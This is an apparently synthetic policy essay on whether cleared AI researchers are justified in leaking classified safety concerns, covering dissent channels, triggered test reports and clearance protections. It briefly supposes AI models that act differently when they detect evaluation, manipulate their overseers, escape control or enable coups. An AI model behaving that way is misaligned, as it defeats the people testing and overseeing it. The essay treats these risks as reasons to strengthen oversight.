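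The risk of a mistaken leak also grows with the number of people who could make one. Suppose forty people work in a compartment, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the public must know a secret. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. When anyone in a group can act alone, the most alarmed member decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. The real risk is much lower, because colleagues influence each other and the threat of prison deters most people from acting on their conclusions. But a would-be leaker should still ask why none of her colleagues reached the same view.

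### What rivals could learn

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed over an alleged leak, set out the security case for AI secrecy in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product and can remove its safeguards. Aschenbrenner worried even more about algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs that make better models possible. He estimated that they could be worth as much to China as having ten to a hundred times more computing power, and thought someone could pass on many of them in a short conversation.

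He also thought secrecy made AI development safer. A country with a lead of a year or two has time to make a dangerous system safe, but one with a lead of a month or two might skip precautions to stay ahead. He therefore wanted AI researchers to have security clearances and work in strictly separated groups.

Harris and Harris (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the company Gladstone AI. They concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Insiders told them that foreign governments were regularly stealing model weights. Most of these sources are anonymous, so readers can't easily check the claims.

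This evidence supports strict secrecy for weights and training methods but gives much less support for hiding a safety problem. News that a military model sometimes ignores its limits would not help a rival build a better model, though it could help an enemy defeat the flawed one. If China has penetrated the companies as deeply as Harris and Harris believe, secrecy may hide some problems from American voters that Beijing already knows about. Much of what Harris and Harris know about poor security came from worried employees, some of whom had managers who dismissed their concerns.

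### Three arguments for disclosure

Delmas accepts that leaking is ordinarily wrong in a democracy. She calls it "political vigilantism" because the leaker crosses the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the government uses its power. But she thinks other duties can outweigh the duty to respect those boundaries. A promise of secrecy does not by itself make leaking wrong, just as a gangster's promise to kill a rival does not oblige him to do it.

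Delmas argues that a leak may be justified if the government is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy, even a legal one, that the public ought to know about and debate. For example, the files Chelsea Manning leaked included counts of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan. Delmas objects that the White House had denied having these counts, though keeping them was not wrong. She also expects a leaker to take serious precautions against harm and to try lawful channels first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.

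Michael Walzer's essay, republished by Majalla, describes whistleblowing as a moral risk that other citizens can judge only afterwards. He thinks an employee should break her promise of secrecy if the work is "clearly illegal or monstrously immoral". In less obvious cases, he asks whether she is "a good worrier". Officials have analysts to help them think through the consequences and colleagues who watch what they do, but a leaker usually decides alone.

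Walzer counts a leak as civil disobedience only if the leaker has tried to persuade a superior, acts openly and gives the material to people she has reason to trust. He also thinks she should normally accept some punishment, which should be milder if she exposed a grave wrong. Delmas does not require openness or acceptance of punishment, because leakers face such heavy retaliation. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *The Secret Sharers* (2018), the political scientist Peter Feaver thought Walzer too ready to defend whistleblowing, while Allison Stanger thought him not ready enough.

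Benkler (2014) argues in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* that security agencies are as prone to groupthink as other large organizations, and that secrecy stops outsiders from correcting them. He compares a leak of conscience to an electric fuse blowing, because it happens when the system does more than one person can tolerate. Officials can't predict who that person will be, which gives them a reason to behave well.

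Benkler wants Congress to create a defense to criminal charges for people who leak classified information. The defendant would have to show that she reasonably believed she was exposing a substantial violation of law or "systemic error, incompetence, or malfeasance". She would also have to show that she took reasonable steps to limit the harm and used a channel likely to inform the public. The government could defeat the defense only with clear and convincing evidence of specific, imminent and substantial harm that outweighed the expected benefits. Damage to the country's reputation from exposing its own wrongdoing would not count. *The Public Interest Defense*, an article in a Northwestern University law journal, describes a similar balancing test by the law professor Heidi Kitrosser but considers genuine reform unlikely.

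| | Sagar | Delmas | Walzer | Benkler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the leak must expose | A violation of law | Serious wrongdoing, or a policy the public ought to debate | Illegal or immoral conduct, or an operation citizens should have debated | Substantial lawbreaking or systemic failure |
| Strength of evidence | Clear and convincing | No fixed standard | No fixed standard | Reasonable belief |
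| Internal channels first | Not a stated condition | Yes, unless useless | Yes | Not a stated condition |
| Limits on harm | Proportionate harm, least drastic disclosure | Serious precautions | No harm to personnel in the field | Reasonable mitigation |

Benkler's test would be hard to apply to a technical warning, as his own examples show. He would deny the defense to Jeffrey Sterling, the CIA officer convicted over the leak about an operation to give Iran flawed nuclear blueprints, because he considers the operation successful and sees no systemic failure in it. But Sterling had taken concerns about the operation to Senate staff. A judge who believed an agency's assurance that its AI model was under control might likewise decide there was no failure to expose.

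### Governments tolerate many leaks

Pozen found that the government had brought only about a dozen criminal cases over leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act. He thinks senior officials tolerate leaks partly because they benefit from them. Officials "plant" secrets in the press to build support for a policy or send a message abroad. Many other disclosures, which he calls "pleaks", have only partial or unclear approval. If prosecutors charged every unauthorized leaker, readers could guess that any leak that didn't lead to charges was a plant, and plants would lose their credibility.

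Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, doubts that officials choose to tolerate damaging leaks. Experienced observers can often spot an officially planted leak by asking who gains from it. He thinks the government holds back from pursuing leakers mainly because of legal, technical and political obstacles. For example, if it routinely subpoenaed American reporters, leakers would turn to foreign publishers.

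Enforcement has also become stricter. The Knight First Amendment Institute counts one Espionage Act conviction for sharing information with the press in the 20th century, but says such prosecutions have been routine since the September 11 attacks.

Pozen's finding that the government tolerates many leaks makes it hard to argue that the secrecy system would collapse if some went unpunished, but it doesn't show that any particular leak is harmless. A cleared AI researcher also couldn't count on that tolerance if her warning embarrassed her agency's leaders, since the leak would be of little use to them.

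### Testing the invented researcher

The researcher's warning would be most serious if the model selects targets for drones. Even then, Sagar's conditions would rule out a leak, because the researcher doesn't know of any law that was broken. Delmas could argue that the public should debate whether to use a weapon that sometimes exceeds its limits. Benkler's category of systemic error might cover an agency that repeatedly ignored such test results, but it fits a single disputed decision less well.

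Her evidence is weaker because the pattern she found may be an artifact of her tests. She might meet Benkler's standard of reasonable belief, but not Sagar's standard of clear and convincing evidence unless someone else reproduced the result.

She has not yet gone to an inspector general or Congress, so she does not meet Delmas's condition on lawful channels. If she filed a report and the agency used the model for months while it sat unread, Delmas's exception for useless channels might apply. Delmas excuses Snowden for skipping the channels because the government had harassed earlier NSA complainants. That is generous to Snowden, because the harassment shows the channels were dangerous, not that they were useless, and the Pentagon's inspector general had largely upheld the earlier complaint.

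A rough calculation can help her judge a leak's likely effect. Let *p* be the chance that she is right about the danger, *q* the chance that a leak would get the fault fixed when the official channels would not, *H* the harm that a fix would prevent, and *C* the expected harm from the leak itself. The leak does more good than harm on average only if *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *p* is 30 percent and *q* is 20 percent, *H* must be nearly 17 times as large as *C*. A leak about a possible catastrophe could pass this test even if *p* and *q* are low, but a small error in her estimates could reverse the result. The calculation also leaves out her promise and the government's democratic authority, so Sagar would not consider it sufficient.

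Publication could do other harm. Walzer fears that leaks lead governments to hide their secrets more carefully and watch employees more closely. Companies may react similarly. DiMolfetta and Croxton report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026) that after an alleged recording attempt, researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

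Walzer's idea that citizens judge a leak afterwards is hard to apply here, because a successful leak could hide the evidence that it was justified. If the agency quietly repaired the model and no accident followed, the public might conclude that the leaker had exaggerated.

On the facts so far, a leak would be very hard to justify. Benkler's conditions come closest to excusing it, mainly because they set a lower standard of evidence and do not require her to try official channels first. Her case would be much stronger if colleagues had reproduced the result, the model selected targets, and the watchdogs had failed to act. Sagar would still object if the agency had broken no law.

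### Warning of a danger without explaining it

Both sides distinguish revealing that a program exists from revealing how it works. Sagar allows that someone might defend Snowden's disclosure of the domestic phone-records program, but sees no case for revealing surveillance methods. Benkler would extend his defense to Perry Fellwock, an early NSA leaker who mainly revealed the existence of long-standing surveillance, not operational details. He would not extend it to Morton Seligman, who leaked decoded Japanese naval messages to a reporter in 1942. Publication could have shown Japan that the United States had broken its codes.

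The AI equivalent of Fellwock's disclosure might be that an agency had deployed a model despite a safety test that found a worrying fault. An enemy who learned which inputs trigger the fault would know how to exploit it, and a rival could use the weights or training methods to help build its own model. Voters don't need any of those details to ask why the agency went ahead. Leaking even the general warning could be a crime, and it would do some harm, because an enemy would learn that there was a weakness worth looking for.

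But if a warning leaves out the details, the public has to trust the person giving it. Readers have better grounds for trust if independent researchers can find the same fault in a public model, or if the argument rests on public knowledge, as much of the Franck Report's did. Confirmation from people with access also helps. OpenAI and Anthropic could announce weaknesses in encryption without publishing a method of attack because they are rivals and both backed the statement. Harris and Harris blacked out parts of their report and randomized the length of the gaps. Readers can check the published espionage cases the report cites, but they have to take the hidden passages on trust.

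The hypothetical researcher would have none of this support if the fault appeared only in the secret version and the agency denied it. She could make her warning more convincing by revealing more, but the most convincing details would also be the most useful to an enemy. Only someone with authorized access to the evidence could check her claim without spreading those details.

### Facts and values

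Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much damage leaks do. Delmas notes that no evidence emerged to support the government's claim that the Pentagon Papers endangered troops. Sagar replies to such arguments that agencies rarely announce which sources or plots they lost track of because of a leak. Outsiders would therefore see little evidence of harm whether or not the leak did damage.

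They also differ on how well secret oversight works. Benkler points out that members of Congress introduced 19 surveillance bills within six months of Snowden's disclosures, after years of inaction. A Senate inquiry then found that the phone-records program had helped in at most one terrorism case, although officials had spoken of 54 foiled plots. Sagar cites official reviews that credited NSA surveillance with contributing to more than fifty counterterrorism investigations. Both claims can be true, because Sagar is describing the agency's foreign programs.

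For AI, the factual dispute could narrow with better evidence on how often models with this kind of fault cause harm, how quickly an enemy could exploit a general warning, and how often inspectors general get a dangerous system fixed.

The disagreement about authority would remain even if everyone accepted that the researcher's model would sometimes kill civilians by mistake and that officials had lawfully decided in secret to use it anyway. Sagar would tell her to resign, because elected leaders are entitled to make such decisions and she is not. Delmas could answer that voters can't hold their leaders responsible for a decision they have never heard of.

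## What arrangements could let cleared staff warn about AI without exposing secrets?

People with authorized access can check a secret warning without spreading the details, if someone has a duty to ask them. Several US agencies have procedures for this, usually called dissent channels, that let an employee argue that a lawful decision was wrong. In a dissent channel, the hypothetical researcher would not have to show a broken rule or a specific danger, which whistleblower law requires, and her managers could not end the matter by calling it a disagreement.

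*Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, distinguishes reporting channels from resolution channels. A reporting channel makes sure leaders hear a dissenting view. A resolution channel also requires the agency to investigate and reach a conclusion. Agencies mostly use resolution channels for technical disputes.

### Differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

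The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, created a channel for resolving internal disagreements in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. An employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. Another procedure, non-concurrence, covers positions still in draft.

Under an NRC directive (2023), an employee normally talks to her managers first. If that fails, she submits a form describing the position she disputes, the consequences if the agency keeps it, and the alternatives she proposes. She also names experts who could review her case. A program manager screens the form, ideally within ten business days, and may try to help the two sides settle quickly.

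If there is no settlement, at least three people review the case. According to POGO, they should come from outside the chains of command involved where feasible, and one should come from the employee's own list. The reviewers and the employee agree on a summary of the issues. The reviewers also read internal documents, interview staff and report to a senior official, who decides. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal.

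An employee may include classified information on the form if she marks and protects it correctly. If she fears exposure, she can also ask a manager to file as her surrogate and carry questions and answers between her and the panel. This would help the researcher less than someone in a large agency, because in a compartment of forty people, her colleagues could probably guess who had run the tests.

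Few people use the procedure. From 2010 to 2018, NRC staff filed a little over three differing professional opinions and almost 15 non-concurrences a year. Some dissents have led to changes. In 2019, after an employee appealed the initial rejection of his dissent about reactor fuel, the NRC clarified its policies and its top career official thanked him in writing.

The evidence on reprisal is discouraging but hard to interpret. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of staff who had filed objections. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. In a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions, every respondent reported some negative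 consequence.

These groups were small, and the response figures in the NRC's own study of reprisal, released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), are blacked out because they might identify the people who answered. Some respondents may also have blamed their dissent for a poor review they would have received anyway. The NRC's inspector general confirmed that several people's scores fell right after they objected, but could not establish that the objection was the cause.

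Staff appear to have made only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years. The study suggests that employees may stay silent because they expect to be disbelieved or to face further retaliation, or because the inspector general might refer the complaint to the managers they are accusing. Congress later required the NRC to report on how it was addressing the findings.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding a differing professional opinion from 135 business days, about six months, to 11–21 (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026)). Mike King, who runs the agency's operations, said that many of the disputes "are not all that safety significant". Staff now rank each dispute by its importance to safety, and reviewers put their other work aside until they finish. In two trials of the shorter non-concurrence procedure, reviews averaged 7.5 business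 days.

An AI agency might replace a model within six months, so it would need something close to the new pace of two to four weeks. But that may be too short for a panel to reproduce a disputed test, and the trials measured only speed.

### The Energy Department's version, and a rule from NASA

The Energy Department's 2005 procedure, modeled partly on the NRC's, covers only technical concerns about the environment, safety and health. It might cover a warning that an AI model could kill people, but probably not one that the model produced unreliable intelligence reports.

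Contractors' employees can appeal to the department's headquarters, which matters because they outnumber its government staff by more than six to one. The procedure is weaker in other respects, since a senior manager at the contractor may make the first decision and the panel can sometimes consist of one person. However, a decision-maker needs a senior department official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendation. POGO found less public information about this channel than about the NRC's, so it is hard to tell how well these rules work.

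NASA created its procedure after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and the case for each position. NASA usually puts the decision on hold during the dispute, but a manager who acknowledges the risk and accepts responsibility for it can go ahead.

That rule would suit a military AI program, where waiting can also lead to deaths. Officials could still deploy the researcher's model, but one of them would have to sign a document recording how often it exceeded its limits. If the model later caused harm, an investigator could see who accepted the risk and what that person knew.

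### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's channel is better known than the NRC's but promises less. The department set it up in April 1972, after younger diplomats objected to the Vietnam War (Berndt and Holzer, *The State Department Dissent Channel*). Messages go to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, who normally reply within 60 days. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) promised "serious, high-level review and response", but the reply doesn't have to address the argument. Some former diplomats told POGO that the reply may just restate existing policy.

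Diplomats can send classified messages through the State Department's Dissent Channel, and department rules exempt the channel from the review required for public writings. But only direct employees of the department and USAID can use it, so a similar rule at a defense agency would exclude researchers employed by contractors.

Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. They are confident that the channel influences policy, sometimes years later. Holzer used to oversee the channel, and outsiders can't test their judgment because the recent examples are still classified. POGO found a few known successes and many users who thought they had wasted their time.

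The State Department forbids retaliation against employees who use its Dissent Channel but has rarely punished it. In 1978 an employment board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia, for using the channel. The ambassador kept his post for another three years. In the 1990s, the department reprimanded Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, for retaliating against two subordinates, but she kept her job. In 2017 more than 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and the message leaked. Trump's press secretary said they "should either get with the program or they can go".

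Officials can also use the channel's confidentiality to keep a warning from Congress. In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed a message by Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who blamed bad policy for failing to prevent the previous year's war in Cyprus. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued that diplomats had written in confidence, and he persuaded the committee to accept a text that mixed Boyatt's words with other material. The State Department did not release the original for more than 30 years.

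In April 2025, the State Department (2025) marked its manual's section on the planning staff as "currently under review". The Secretary of State can rewrite the channel's rules without asking Congress.

### A dissent procedure for a state AI program

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what the US government should do if it takes over the development of artificial general intelligence, without taking a position on whether it should. Her proposals draw on interviews with AI safety and governance experts, but no agency has tried them on a secret AI program.

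She recommends a resolution channel modeled on the NRC's, open to both government staff and contractors. The panel could be drawn from an internal audit team that is separate from the people building the models. Dissenters could go through a surrogate and appeal the panel's decision. In the hypothetical case, the people who decided to deploy the model would no longer be the ones judging the researcher's results. The researcher would still depend on the auditors' independence, though, and an audit team inside the program answers to the program's leaders.

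Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, much as Toyota factory workers can stop the production line. The employee would contact a designated person, who would pause the run. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and a board of experts would make the final decision.

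She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power. As an alternative, she suggests letting staff request a pause that reviewers must consider quickly, which would be safer unless a model could escape control within minutes. The researcher's model has already finished training, and halting a system that soldiers rely on could be more dangerous than halting an experiment. NASA's rule therefore seems a better starting point for deployed models.

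The law might not protect people who use a dissent channel. The Office of Special Counsel told POGO that such protection was "untested". Both POGO and Hastings-Woodhouse want Congress to settle the question.

Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover uncertain dangers that current law probably excludes. The test may be too broad, because a disclosure expected to lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent would satisfy it. Congress could require a meaningful reduction, although nobody knows how to measure one precisely.

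### Reports triggered by test results

With triggered reports, the program decides in advance which results its staff must report and to whom, so a warning depends less on one person's courage. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reports at regular intervals, each time the computing power used for training increases by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping work.

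Suppose the researcher's contract required a report whenever a model exceeded its limits in more than 1 percent of runs that resembled ordinary use. Her finding of 6 percent would go to the agency and the auditors automatically, so she would not have to accuse her managers or bypass them. If they suppressed the report, she could complain that a required document was missing, which is much easier to prove than that the model is dangerous.

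The rule would have to specify how many runs to make, because managers who wanted to avoid a report could otherwise order a small test. If a model's true violation rate is 6 percent, 50 runs will show no violation only about 4.5 percent of the time (0.94⁵⁰). If the true rate is 0.1 percent, 50 runs will show none about 95 percent of the time.

The design also relies on the tests that her finding puts in doubt. A model that behaves well whenever it detects an evaluation would never trigger a report based on standard evaluations. The list of triggers would therefore have to include a difference in behavior between test-like and ordinary inputs, and the program would have to update the list as researchers discovered new faults. Someone would still have to report any problem that wasn't on the list.

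For urgent results, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried warnings of national security threats to the president and other top officials since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. By 1979, it delivered each message to all its recipients simultaneously. An AI version whose recipients included an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees would prevent one official from holding back a warning, as officials did with Szilard's petition and the complaint against Tulsi Gabbard. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the National Security Agency could run the AI system, but the agency would have a conflict of interest if the faulty model were its own.

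### Qualified readers and lawyers

Even a prompt warning is of little use if nobody who receives it can understand it. *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide by Ganz and Koch (2026), recommends that every agency receiving AI complaints have technical experts on its staff or readily available. It also cites the European Union's deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback. Ganz and Koch wrote for lawmakers regulating AI companies and did not address classified work, but agencies handling classified complaints have a greater need for their own experts because an inspector general can't send secret test logs to a university.

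Inspectors general and the intelligence committees could each hire a few AI specialists and clear them before a complaint arrives. Congress once had its own expert staff in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995. The specialists could rerun the researcher's tests to check whether she had found a fault or an artifact. Recruiting them would be difficult because AI companies pay far more than the government, and an agency could still refuse to admit the specialists to the compartment.

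The researcher also needs a lawyer who can hear the classified part of her story. Guantánamo detainees' lawyers have obtained clearances and worked with secret files in a secure office near Washington, so the arrangement is practical. A standing list of cleared lawyers, with a deadline for admitting one to the relevant program, would let her ask before filing her report whether it qualifies. But lawyers who depend on the government for access may hesitate to challenge it, a weakness exposed when President Trump revoked Mark Zaid's clearance.

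### Protecting the job and the clearance

Ganz and Koch would protect reasonable warnings about serious dangers, much as federal law already does. They would also protect "duty speech", meaning reports an employee makes as part of her normal work. The researcher would need this protection because finding faults is her job, so her employer could argue that her report was routine work and not whistleblowing. If the company punished her within 90 days, the law would presume retaliation.

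Their guide advises against protecting disclosures to the public, on the ground that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. It would be unprecedented for most private employees, but Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, won it in 2015 for disclosing unclassified information.

The 90-day presumption would not help much if the company could blame its action on a revoked clearance, so an independent reviewer would have to examine the revocation. The external panels now open to intelligence staff can only advise the agency head. In Canada, an outside review agency can hear complaints from people who lose their jobs or contracts because officials deny them a clearance, but it too can only recommend a remedy.

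A stronger American version would require the agency to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have revoked the clearance anyway, as the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed in 2025. It would also make the panel's ruling binding. Under a milder version, the panel could award pay and inform Congress but not restore access. The researcher would keep her income, but the program would still lose the person who found the fault.

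In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that leaders with advanced AI might no longer need the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped past attempts to seize power. Their recommended safeguards include whistleblower protection. If the president or the head of an AI program were the danger, a dissent channel that ended in that person's office would be worthless, so someone in Congress would have to receive the warning directly.

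### The main objections

Each of these designs lets more people know a secret. A panel of three, a surrogate, a lawyer and two congressional specialists would add seven people to a compartment of forty. Any of them could leak the secret or become a target for foreign spies. The program could reduce the risk by choosing its reviewers when the compartment opens, before there is a dispute, and by letting them inspect test results without seeing the model's weights or the military plans. But standing reviewers may grow close to the managers, which is a reason to let the dissenter choose one of them.

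Complaints also take up time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, argues that the NRC must hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources". The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and staff formally dispute about ten or fewer, so the total burden is small, although a single dispute can seriously delay a project. Screening disputes by importance makes sense if someone other than the project's managers does it.

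Presidents of both parties have resisted limits on their control of secrets. In 1998, the Clinton administration's Justice Department argued that the Constitution barred Congress from letting employees bring it classified information without their superiors' permission. The present administration argues in the Zaid case that courts cannot review a clearance revocation at all, so it would probably challenge a binding review panel. The outcome is uncertain because *Egan* did not settle how much review Congress may provide.

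A watchdog may also side with the agency. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent congressional offices an unclassified report on the danger that a dam failure posed to a reactor downstream. His superiors complained to the inspector general, the official responsible for protecting whistleblowers, who referred Criscione to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Prosecutors declined the case, and he kept his job.

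The president can also remove the people who run such a system. Trump removed the inspectors general in January 2025 and an NRC commissioner that June, although the law allowed the commissioner's removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her proposed board binding authority over an AI project, but its members would face the same threat. Sending each report to several recipients offers some protection, because a president would have to replace or silence all of them.

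### Statute, executive order or contract

| Change | Contract between company and agency | Executive order or agency rule | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel for technical disputes | Enough for one company's cleared staff | Enough for an agency's own staff | Needed for certain protection from reprisal |
| Triggered reports | Enough for reports to the agency | Could cover every agency | Needed to guarantee delivery to Congress |
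| AI specialists for watchdogs | Can require the company to cooperate | Inspectors general can hire within their budgets | Needed for new funding |
| Cleared lawyers | Company can agree to pay them | President can order agencies to admit them | Needed for a right that courts enforce |
| Review of revoked clearances | Company can promise other work at the same pay | President can create a panel, and a successor can abolish it | Needed for binding rulings or wider court review |
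| Protection for warnings about uncertain catastrophes | Company can promise not to retaliate | Can limit reprisals by agencies | Needed for a right to sue |

Contracts are the quickest option, though they bind only the parties that sign them. A clause could define OpenAI's promise to keep cleared researchers "in the loop" by giving them access to test logs, a list of results they must report and a panel to settle disputes. It could also require an official to sign before anyone deploys a model over the researchers' objection. The parties could publish most of these terms without revealing anything about the model.

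The clause, like a company's own safety policy, might not count as a rule under whistleblower law. The Pentagon could remove that doubt by writing the same duties into its procurement regulations. The duties would then also apply to companies that had not asked for them.
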